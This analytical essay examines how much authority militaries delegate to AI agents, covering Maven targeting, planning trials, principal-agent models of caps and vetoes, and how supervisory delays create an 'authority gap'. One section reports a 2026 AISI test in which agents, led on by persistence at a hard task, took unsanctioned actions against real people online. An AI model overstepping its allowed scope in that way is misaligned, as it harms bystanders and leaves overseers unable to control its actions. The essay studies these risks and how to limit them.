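The Maven Smart System is the American military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting, and Palantir is its principal contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box on live video. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the available ways to strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. Anthropic's Claude has powered the system's language features.

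CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In earlier exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team that had relied on more than 2,000 people.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said in March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift data, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. His statement describes who had formal authority. Judging who had real authority would require knowing how often officers rejected the systems' suggestions and which possible targets the systems ranked too low for anyone to consider, but the published accounts include neither.

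Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a worry that people may rely too much on the system. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that AI reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. Either may be right, but the main public evidence is the campaign's speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not by itself show that review was inadequate, because many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some targets long before the war.

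Some early reports claimed that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to review suggestions from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the commanders themselves set an important part of the filter on what the officers saw.

The war's most disputed case is the bombing of an Iranian school. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list, a listing that could have happened with or without AI. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it was still unconfirmed in March whether AI had any part in planning or carrying out the strike.

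### The Nellis trial

AI systems also draw up options for commanders. The US Air Force tested this in a 2025 trial called DASH 3. Seven teams of software developers worked with American, Canadian and British officers on courses of action, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced them in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

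One participating officer described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data and translated the written material before the software received the problem. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do that preparation, which also involves selection, under pressure.

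The trial measured the quality of individual plans, but a commander also needs a good range to choose from. If the best course is to wait, a list of five viable ways to intercept a boat does not help much.

Even when a system produces more options, the commander still sees only a filtered set. In an earlier trial in the series, according to the U.S. Department of War, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. A commander who spent a minute on each of one vendor's roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would need five hours, so someone or something must choose the few that the commander sees. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told AFCEA that with a human "on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and does the triage, ranking and sequencing, while the human makes some final decisions.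 On this description, the computer has much of the real authority, although the human keeps formal authority.

### Is a final human decision enough?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that having a person make the formal decision is not enough, at least when agents built on language models combine the data from which people choose targets. She compares such an agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen in the area and that the suspect has the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to charge an innocent man, but what the officer left out explains the mistake. At a minimum, Davidovic argues, human judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation of why a strike happened.

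She considers the reply that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She answers that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and revises them from memory can end up too far from anyone's intentions for those intentions to explain the result. She argues that live supervision would not solve this either, because there is too much processing for people to follow, so the supervisor would have to be another AI system. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for this work for the foreseeable future, but says it is unclear how much they already use them.

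The analogy works because the missing evidence was decisive. Police officers leave things out of every file, but most omissions would not change a prosecutor's decision. The real authority an agent gains by filtering therefore depends on how often it leaves out something that would have changed the operator's decision, and on whether the operator can find out.

### Epistemic delegation

When an agent filters information, the company that built it may also influence what the operator sees. *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) uses its title to mean a state's reliance on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge behind its military decisions. The article's main example is Palantir's work in Ukraine, where the company's systems reportedly combine satellite images, drone video, radar and ground reports into one picture. Palantir's software affects which data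 enter that picture and which threats stand out, often in ways that outsiders cannot inspect, even though the company does not command anyone. An army that comes to depend on the software will also find it hard to replace.

Suppose a company sets its software to hide any contact with less than a 30% chance of being a warship. This technical setting also determines how many false alarms a navy will tolerate in exchange for fewer surprises. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political choices can enter a system's design in this way without commanders noticing.

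There is better evidence that operators depend on AI companies than that those companies distort what operators see. According to CSIS, senior Pentagon technology official Emil Michael said after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch to another on classified networks. This shows that a company can be hard to replace, but not that it changed any commander's view of a battle.

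### Human staffs also filter

Richards and Arrington point out that military staffs exist because one person cannot absorb all the intelligence, logistics and terrain data that a decision requires. Officers leave information out because they are tired, want to please a superior or have a favourite plan. Aghion and Tirole developed their theory for human organisations, and their formula does not depend on whether the agent is a machine.

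AI may also let a commander see more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock, but nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. An agent that discards 99% of such material may still show a commander far more than a human staff could. An article in Small Wars Journal accepts that these systems can improve awareness, and that their logs may make decisions easier to reconstruct.

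This reply is strong on the commander's control, but it does not fully answer Davidovic. When human staff filter the data, the decisive judgement may be theirs rather than the commander's, but they can explain it and answer for it.

An opponent who learns what the agent misses can also make it less effective than random viewing. Suppose ten raiders cross the strait in a month. Officers have time to watch only a random 5% of the video and recognise every raider they see, so they catch half a raider on average. An agent that watches everything and flags 80% of raiders catches eight. If the other navy discovers which type of boat the agent misses and sends only that type, the agent catches none, while random viewing still catches half a raider. The operator would do best to use the agent and keep some officers watching randomly chosen footage.

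### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a random sample of what the agent discards. Independent analysts could count the readings in it that would have changed a decision. If they checked 300 and found none, they could be about 95% confident that the share was below 1%. But an agent that discards 100,000 readings a night could still be discarding up to 1,000 important ones. Finding rare omissions would take a much larger sample, or one that concentrated on the contacts an opponent would most want to hide. Auditing a human staff in the same way would show whether the agent was any worse.

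Planting known errors in the agent's proposals during exercises would be more informative than counting how often officers overrule the agent. A low overrule rate could mean that the agent is usually right or that nobody is checking. The rate could also be low because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, agents may not propose things they expect a superior to reject. If officers caught 60 of 100 planted errors on a quiet day and 10 of 100 under pressure, those rates would be rough estimates of E.

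Researchers could test for framing by giving several groups of officers the same facts in different orders. They could test for selection by giving some groups the agent's summary and others the same summary plus a few randomly chosen items the agent had discarded. If the added items often improved decisions, the agent's filter would be doing harm.

The claim about private companies needs a separate test, in which two companies' systems process the same recorded data and officers make decisions from each system's output. If the decisions differed, the choice of company would be affecting them. Even if they matched, both systems might be missing the same things, which only people working from the raw data could find.

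## How much authority to delegate

An operator can avoid false and selective reports by letting the agent act on what it has seen without asking first. The agent then uses all its information, but it does what it prefers, which may not be what the operator would have done. The operator can also set limits in advance and let the agent act freely within them.

### Reports, free action and limits

The earlier cheap-talk model gives the commander's average loss under each arrangement. In that model, the state θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the commander wants a response equal to θ, and the agent wants a response equal to θ + b, where b is its bias. With a bias of 0.1, a commander who acts on the agent's report has an average squared loss of 0.031.

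An agent with full discretion always chooses θ + 0.1, so every response is 0.1 too strong and the loss is 0.1² = 0.010 in every state. That is about a third of what the commander loses by keeping the decision.

A cap on the agent's responses does slightly better. If the cap is c, the agent gets its way in states below c − b, where the commander loses b². In higher states the cap rules out the agent's favourite response, so it chooses c. Averaged over all states,

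expected loss = b² × (c − b) + ⅓ × [b³ + (1 − c)³].

Raising the cap slightly adds to the loss at a rate of b² and reduces it at a rate of (1 − c)². The best cap is where the two are equal, at c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1 the cap is 0.9, and the loss is

0.01 × 0.8 + ⅓ × (0.001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0087.

*Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) gives the general formula for this minimum, b² × (1 − 4b/3). *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains that the best cap is the response the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds. A cap of 0.9 meets this condition because it binds in states above 0.8, and the average of those states is 0.9.

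Holmström posed this problem in 1977, in work published in 1984, and showed that in the uniform-quadratic case the principal should let the agent choose anything within a single interval. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends this result to more general conditions, provided the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal should delegate a decision to a biased agent, rather than ask the agent for a report and make the decision itself, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. If an agent with bias b decides, it shifts each response by b, which causes a loss of b². If it reports instead, the same bias makes the principal doubt the whole scale of reports, and for small biases the loss is roughly b/3. At a bias of 0.01, the loss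 from asking is about 33 times the loss from delegating.

| Agent's bias | Loss if the commander acts on reports | Loss if the agent acts freely | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

### When the operator should keep the decision

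Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, a commander who lets the agent act freely loses more than the 0.083 lost by ignoring it. Delegating with a cap is still better than ignoring the agent until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the best cap is 0.5, the same action an uninformed commander would choose.

How much to delegate depends as much on what the commander already knows as on the agent's bias. If a satellite image has already narrowed the state to a band 0.2 wide, the commander can choose the middle of the band with an average loss of only 0.2² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.003. Giving an agent with a bias of 0.1 any amount of discretion would not reduce that loss.

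The case for delegating is also weaker if reports are better than cheap talk. A commander who could verify everything the agent reported would lose only time by keeping the decision. Even unverifiable reports can be better than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which managers had to choose one of three projects and only a worker knew which was best. Usually both wanted the same project, but in one state of the world the worker's favourite was the manager's worst. A manager could either decide after hearing from the worker or let the worker choose from a list that the manager could shorten. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if interests coincide more than 70% of the time, remove one if they coincide between about 52% and 70% of the time, and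 leave the worker no choice below that.

Managers shortened the list as conflict became more likely. But they often kept the decision for themselves, and the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they did. Keeping the decision was more reasonable than it looks, since workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted their messages mainly when those interests conflicted. An AI agent's reports would probably be less reliable in a war, because models that report honestly in neutral conditions often stop doing so under pressure.

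A common compromise is to let the agent propose actions and give a human a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects to be overruled has a reason to shape its proposals so that they pass, which makes them less informative about the facts. But *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) recounts that Marino found vetoes superior under different assumptions, and that Mylovanov showed a veto to be as good as the best set of limits if the principal can choose what happens after a refusal. An operator who relies on a human veto should therefore choose carefully what the agent does after a refusal, such as whether a patrol vessel holds position or returns to port.

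### When the link fails

Under partial autonomy, the agent acts alone up to the cap and refers anything stronger to the commander. Arve and Honryo work out the best cap when the principal is reachable only some of the time, on the assumption that a referral reveals the true state. Let p be the chance that the commander cannot be reached. An agent that needs a stronger response and can't get through has to settle for the cap, so responses that are too weak now cost only p × (1 − c)² at the margin. The best cap becomes

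c = 1 − b ÷ √p.

The agent should do less alone when the link is more reliable. With a bias of 0.1 and a link that fails more than about 1% of the time, the cap should be 0.86 if the link fails half the time and 0.68 if it fails 10% of the time.

The formula assumes that link failures are random, which is a poor assumption when an adversary can jam the link. Suppose the commander plans for failures 10% of the time, sets the cap at 0.68 and expects a loss of about 0.007. The other navy jams the link only when it sends a serious threat, which is when the agent needs to refer. Every referral then fails and the loss rises to 0.017, almost double the loss under a 0.9 cap, even though the link works on more than two-thirds of nights. An operator should set the limits according to how often the link will fail when the agent needs it, which may be far more often than it fails on average.

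Suppose an agent must always ask before acting. It reports with perfect honesty, but does nothing (a response of 0) whenever it can't reach the operator. Its average loss while cut off is one third. If the link fails more than 2.6% of the time, this arrangement has a higher average loss than letting the agent act freely under a 0.9 cap.

### An opponent who knows the limits

These averages all assume that nobody chooses the state, but an opponent can choose when to approach and with what. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know how likely each state is and so judges every arrangement by its worst case. Under the 0.9 cap, the loss is 0.01 in every state up to 0.8 and again at 1, and lower between those points. An opponent who knows this avoids the states where the loss is lower, and the cap loses its whole advantage over free action. The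 paper proves that no fixed limit beats free action in the worst case when the bias is at most 0.5. When the bias is larger, the best fixed rule is to ignore the agent and always respond with 0.5.

If headquarters set an overly cautious cap of 0.5 and the other navy found out, that navy could send its most dangerous raider. The loss would then be 0.25, which is 25 times the loss from free action.

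Random limits can do better than fixed ones. For an agent with a bias of 0.5, He and colleagues describe a principal who fixes the response at 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise allows anything from 0.5 to 1. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the best random rule reduces it to about 0.17. But at a bias of 0.1, the best random rule improves on letting the agent act freely by only about one part in 8,000, so the method is useful only with badly biased agents. It also doesn't help if the opponent can probe the agent and discover the limits in force before acting. The same rule remains best if the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have, which is an advantage for an operator who is unsure of an AI agent's dispositions.

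The best random rules always allow one low default response and always forbid the responses just above it. In a quiet state, a biased agent would like to go slightly beyond the default. The gap forces it to choose between the default and doing much more than it wants, so it keeps to the default. Economists have found other reasons for such gaps. Ball and Gao show that forbidding the response an agent would pick without knowing the facts can give it a reason to learn them. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that when only a few states are possible, the best limits rule out compromises. In the strait, a rule with a gap might let the vessel hold its station or carry out a full interception, but not edge closer.

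### Small steps and irreversible ones

Limits on single actions can't easily stop a vessel from gradually approaching an opposing coast. Suppose the patrol vessel may move half a mile towards any suspicious contact without asking. If the other navy sends six boats, one after another, the vessel could end the night three miles nearer the opposing coast without breaking a rule. A limit on its total distance from station would prevent this. Many other cumulative limits are harder to write, because nobody can list in advance every combination of permitted moves that the other navy would treat as a threat.

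The model also treats a response that is too strong as no worse than one that is equally too weak. That is reasonable for steering a patrol vessel but not for opening fire. A simple rule for acts with serious consequences is that the agent should act without asking only if

chance the threat is real × harm from waiting > chance it isn't × harm from acting wrongly.

Suppose that waiting for the operator's answer does 50 units of harm if the boat is a raider, wrongly hailing a fishing boat does 1, and wrongly sinking one does 1,000. The agent should then hail the boat if the chance that it is a raider is above 2%, and fire without asking only if that chance is above 95%. If its sensor data suggest a 60% chance, it should hail the boat at once but ask its operator before firing. If the link to the operator is down, it should hold its fire, even though waiting may do harm.

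### The authority gap

A limit works only if something stops the agent from crossing it, and often that is an officer watching a screen. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, Burak Oktenli argues that relying on this kind of supervision creates an "authority gap". If a system acts by default while a human supervises it, any action it finishes before the human can intervene was in practice never authorised. Suppose a vessel needs 20 seconds to turn and ram a boat, while the officer needs 10 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 5 to send an order. The order would arrive 25 seconds too late, and Oktenli adds that an enemy can plan around this delay.

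Taken literally, the argument covers too many cases. A commander who tells an agent to hail every ship within two miles has authorised each hail, even if nobody reviews them. The argument is convincing where the commander allowed an action only because somebody was supposed to be able to stop it. If nobody can, the commander has granted much more authority than intended.

Measuring the gap requires timing the whole response. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026) lists detecting the problem, deciding, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. A good average can hide occasional long delays, and an opponent would try to strike during one, for instance at a change of watch. The order must also reach every process the agent has given work to. Otherwise the operator's screen may show that the agent has stopped while another program carries on.

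Oktenli proposes to close the gap with a check outside the AI model, at the point where it acts, so that an enemy who deceives the model cannot also bypass the check. Before a high-stakes action, the system would have to hold for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation arrived. Low-stakes, reversible actions such as gathering more sensor data could go ahead without review. This fits the calculation about hailing and firing, but an opponent who knows that the system aborts by default can block its high-stakes actions by jamming the link. Inaction can also be dangerous, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a vessel that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision.

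In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person makes each decision with the machine's help, and at the highest, people exercise control only through design, testing and doctrine. They propose adjusting the level to the mission, with more human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy where time is short. This is difficult when a mission is both risky and urgent. If a fast boat that may be full of fishermen will reach a warship in forty seconds, people can exercise careful judgement only beforehand, when they set the machine's limits.

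### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders, which shows how far some agents will go when nothing stops them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of its 35.

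The agents did not break out of their test environment, the most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The test conditions were also permissive, so these figures don't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, though in others an agent exceeded it despite having the instructions it needed. Permissive conditions don't fully explain such behavior, however. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions during regular use, with minimal effect.

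AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had in effect assumed that they would use it only for that purpose. It attributes what followed mainly to the agents' persistence in looking for a way to finish a difficult task. An agent can exceed its authority without hostile aims, so a commander can't rely on good aims alone to keep it within its limits.

Security staff ended every run within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the test as it ran, so the alert came from general monitoring of the institute's systems. The authority gap lasted up to three days, nearly all of it before anyone noticed the behaviour.

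### Flying the YFQ-42A

A test pilot with a hand on the controls delegates very little authority to the aircraft. Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he describes flight tests of one model, the YFQ-42A, in autumn 2025. With a single keystroke, he went from piloting the jet to a role he compares to a dog handler's.

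On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a marked area. It had to work out which way to turn as it approached the boundary, which is easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search took over and sent the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

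*Search* doesn't conclude that pilots should always cancel an unexpected action. When older uncrewed aircraft lose contact, they follow a fixed script, so anything unexpected is probably a fault. An agent may depart from what the operator expected because it has found a better solution, and an operator who cancels every surprise has no reason to choose an agent over a remote-controlled drone. This is a form of Dessein's argument, since overriding the agent discards its information.

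Whether a pilot should override an agent depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that 80% of an agent's surprising manoeuvres are sound, that cancelling a sound one does 10 units of harm, and that allowing a bad one does 100. Overriding does 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of harm on average, while letting the agent continue does 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the pilot should override. A test flight is like this, because little is lost if the aircraft flies a dull heading. In combat, a sound manoeuvre might save a pilot's life. If cancelling it does 50 units of harm, overriding does 40 on average, and the pilot should let the agent continue.

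The calculation needs a figure for how often an agent's surprising actions are sound, and Search doesn't give one. The one surprise he describes from a flight was a mistake. He also describes a more ambiguous case, in which an agent cuts across its patrol area after losing a corner of it, but that case is hypothetical. He proposes using simulators to map how reliable an agent is at each kind of task, and comparing the conditions it trained in with those it will meet, which an opponent will try to make different.

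He also wants a manual for supervising agents that treats the operator's attention as part of the risk. One person can land one drone with a joystick but might manage hundreds on fixed patrols. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give an order only once every five minutes, and at 500 miles an hour an aircraft covers about 42 miles in that time. So the same agent has far more real authority when it accompanies a busy pilot. Search would therefore rate a task as harder for the agent if commands are likely to arrive less often than the task requires.

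### Mission command

Armed forces already use mission command to work with subordinates they can't reach. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. In terms of the delegation model, commanders set loose limits and try to make the bias small. Years of shared training bring an officer's judgement closer to the commander's and teach the commander where it still differs.

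In a War on the Rocks commentary, a cyber specialist who proposes commanding AI agents this way argues that a commander must understand subordinates, give them a clear intent and learn to trust them by watching how they perform when out of contact. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

AI agents can receive an intent expressed in ordinary language. The writer's evidence that they act on it comes from a hobby project, a set of agents that hunt for underpriced computer hardware. These agents compete with rival buyers, and a bad purchase costs little. The July incident is a warning about settings where mistakes do more harm. The agents there attacked bystanders while pursuing the task they had been given. A good officer would have understood without being told that the task did not include this.

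An agent is harder to understand than an officer because its abilities don't follow the usual order of difficulty. The commentary cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can't assume that an agent that succeeds at hard tasks will manage easy ones, and would have to qualify it task by task. Search reached the same view from flying, and suggests that an agent trained for one mission in a rectangular area may adapt better to a different mission than to an area of another shape.

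Trust also depends on who controls the model. The commentary argues that commanders need to hold the model's weights (its parameters) so that they can probe it and train it for their own missions. Few units could do this with the strongest commercial models, because the providers don't release the weights. The writer would accept a smaller, somewhat less capable model that a unit can run and examine itself, in order to be surer of how the agent will behave.

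A person who takes a position in a chain of command becomes answerable for what they do in it, but an AI agent does not. The commentary therefore concludes that the commander must be responsible for all of the risk. The commander's legal obligations are a separate matter.

Well-founded trust in an agent may not last. An officer qualified for a task doesn't usually lose the skill overnight, but Search warns that an agent could go wrong because of a bug in its latest software update, even with ten thousand years of perfect training data. If the patrol agent receives an update in port, the commander should return it to narrow limits until it passes the tests again.

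## Choosing an agent unlike oneself to influence an opponent

An operator can sometimes do better with an agent whose goals differ from the operator's, because an opponent who knows the agent's goals will adjust its plans to them. Economists call choosing an agent for this reason strategic delegation. Commanders, by contrast, usually want subordinates whose judgement is close to their own.

### A driver who won't swerve

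In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, since the other driver must then swerve or crash. Hiring a chauffeur who never swerves would work just as well, provided the other driver knew the chauffeur's reputation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the general idea to Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. A player who gives an agent an irreversible instruction is committed to it, even if the player later prefers to do something else.

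John Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985, in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*. Suppose a firm earns 100 while it has a market to itself, 40 if it shares the market with a newcomer, and 10 if it fights the newcomer in a price war. An owner who cares only about profit will share, so the newcomer enters. But if the owner hires a manager who cares about market share and will therefore fight, a newcomer who knows this and would lose money in a price war stays away. The owner keeps the full 100 without a price war.

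### Two owners and two managers

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides can choose their managers' incentives. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is a number a minus total output, each unit costs c to make, and a − c is 30. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns

profit = q₁ × (30 − q₁ − q₂).

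An owner who decides alone does best by producing (30 − q₂)/2, half of what the rival leaves room for. When both owners do this, each makes 10 units, the price is 10 above cost, and each owner earns 100.

Now suppose the first owner hires a manager and pays for sales revenue as well as profit. Such a manager gives less weight to costs than the owner does. If the manager ignores an amount s of the cost of each unit, the manager produces

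q₁ = (30 + s − q₂)/2.

The rival owner knows about the manager's pay, expects the extra output to push down the price, and cuts production. Solving the two equations together gives 10 + 2s/3 units for the first firm and 10 − s/3 for the rival. The price is 10 − s/3 above cost, so the first owner earns

(10 + 2s/3) × (10 − s/3).

The first owner's profit is largest when s is 7.5. The first firm then makes 15 units, the rival makes 7.5, and the price is 7.5 above cost, so the first owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56.25.

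The owner could not have achieved this by announcing an output of 15. If the rival believed the announcement and made 7.5 units, the owner's most profitable output would be only 11.25, which would earn about 126.6. The rival would foresee this and ignore the announcement. Hiring the manager makes the threat believable because the manager wants to produce 15.

The rival can hire a manager too. If the second manager ignores s₂ of the unit cost, the first owner's best choice of s is 7.5 − s₂/4, and the second owner's best choice follows the same formula with the roles swapped. Both owners are making their best choice when each manager ignores 6. Each firm then makes 12 units, the price is only 6 above unit cost, and each owner earns 72.

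| Who has an aggressive manager | First owner earns | Second owner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first (s = 7.5) | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Both (s = 6) | 72 | 72 |
| Only the second (s = 6) | 64 | 112 |

Both owners would prefer the first row to the third, but neither gains by stopping alone. If the first owner returned to plain profit-seeking, the second firm's manager would expand from 12 units to 14, and the first owner's earnings would fall from 72 to 64. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) also finds that, however many firms compete in this way, all of them would be better off if none delegated. The incentive to delegate weakens as the number of firms grows, because one firm's aggression then has little effect on the others. With ten firms, each manager would ignore less than 3 of the unit cost.

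An owner can defend against a rival's aggressive manager by fixing output at 10 in advance, with an order that nobody can change. The rival then has nobody to influence, and can do no better than produce 10 as well. Fershtman and Judd point out that this defence is unattractive when demand is uncertain, because owners want managers who can respond to conditions the owners cannot see. Operators send AI agents into contested settings for much the same reason, but an agent's ability to adapt to its opponent also lets the opponent influence what it does.

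### When a gentler agent is better

The best kind of agent depends on how the opponent will respond. Fershtman and Judd also studied firms that sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. When one firm raises its price in this market, the other finds it profitable to raise its own. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is less aggressive than the owner, and both owners earn more than they would without managers.

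In the strait, the better agent for the commander depends on how the other navy would respond to interceptions, which the theory does not predict. An agent that is quick to intercept would serve the commander well if that navy kept its boats at home as a result, but an agent known for restraint would be better if the navy answered each interception by sending a warship.

If the opponent also relies on AI agents, a tough agent may work badly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. A reputation for never backing down therefore gains an operator little against opponents like these, though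 newer models have replaced all three and no lives were at risk in the simulation.

An operator can also commit itself to restraint by using an agent known for it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who can act through an AI agent that is unable to cheat. Two strangers meet, and each can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but cooperate only if they think the other person probably will. Without AI agents, nobody cooperates unless such people make up at least half the population. If some of them can visibly use an agent that cannot cheat, cooperation becomes possible once such people exceed one sixth of the population. If people can see which agent they are facing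 only half the time, the share needed rises to one third.

Selfish people can also see that an agent is restrained, and take advantage of it. Ao and Wu show that selfish people therefore earn more, so if people tend to copy whoever earns most, cooperative people become rarer until nobody uses the restrained agent. In one version of the model, people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is free to cheat, which sometimes removes the selfish people's advantage. This remedy isn't available to a navy, because it can't refuse to deal with an opposing navy across a strait.

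### Can the opponent see what the agent wants?

In the duopoly, the aggressive manager helps the owner only because the rival knows how the manager is paid. If the pay is secret, the rival has no reason to cut production and keeps making 10 units. A manager who ignores 7.5 of the unit cost then makes 13.75 units, and the owner earns about 86 instead of 100.

Showing the rival a contract is not enough if the owner can replace it later. Once the rival has cut production to 7.5, the owner would like to earn 126.6 by privately telling the manager to maximise profit instead. A rival who suspects this will not cut production.

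Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts opponents cannot see cannot commit anybody if a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, the two have the same preferences over income and effort, and everybody knows both facts. He added that these conditions usually fail in practice. Terms that a principal adopts for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the agent, may then commit the agent as a side effect. Similarly, a commander in the strait might let the vessel act alone because the radio link is poor, without meaning to influence the other navy. But if that navy knows the link is poor, it also knows that the commander may be unable to call the vessel off.

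AI agents meet the visibility condition better than people in one respect. An opponent who has a model's weights can test copies of the agent, as its operator can, to see which threats and offers work on it. The weights also stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas an officer with a fierce reputation may lose their nerve.

But an agent's conduct also depends on its instructions, which an operator can change quickly and privately. In the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a line in each agent's prompt set how far ahead it should look when pursuing profit, which strongly affects whether firms can keep prices high. Rivals saw at most an agent's past prices, never its prompt. An opponent that has tested the same model under other instructions may therefore have learned very little about the agent it will meet.

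Agents can already announce some facts about themselves. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to present a card giving its identity, provider, version and abilities. The card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. For a commitment to be fully believable, the operator would have to prove that the vessel is running the published weights under the published instructions, and that no later message from headquarters can override them. This would be risky in a contested setting, because an opponent with an exact copy of the agent can search it for weaknesses, and a commander who cannot override the agent cannot correct its mistakes.

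An opponent may find limits set by the provider easier to believe than the operator's promises. According to Ao and Wu, OpenAI sets some rules that neither developers nor users can override, and Anthropic has similar "hard constraints". An operator can't remove such a limit by rewriting a prompt, but could switch to another company's model. Because these limits restrain an agent, they help an operator who wants to appear peaceful more than one who wants to appear dangerous.

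An operator also has a reason to want an imperfect restraint. Ao and Wu find that an agent restrained from cheating becomes slightly more attractive to its user if the restraint occasionally fails, because the opponent still cooperates and the user can sometimes cheat. In their model the opponent knows how often the restraint fails, but a real operator would be tempted to say that it never does.

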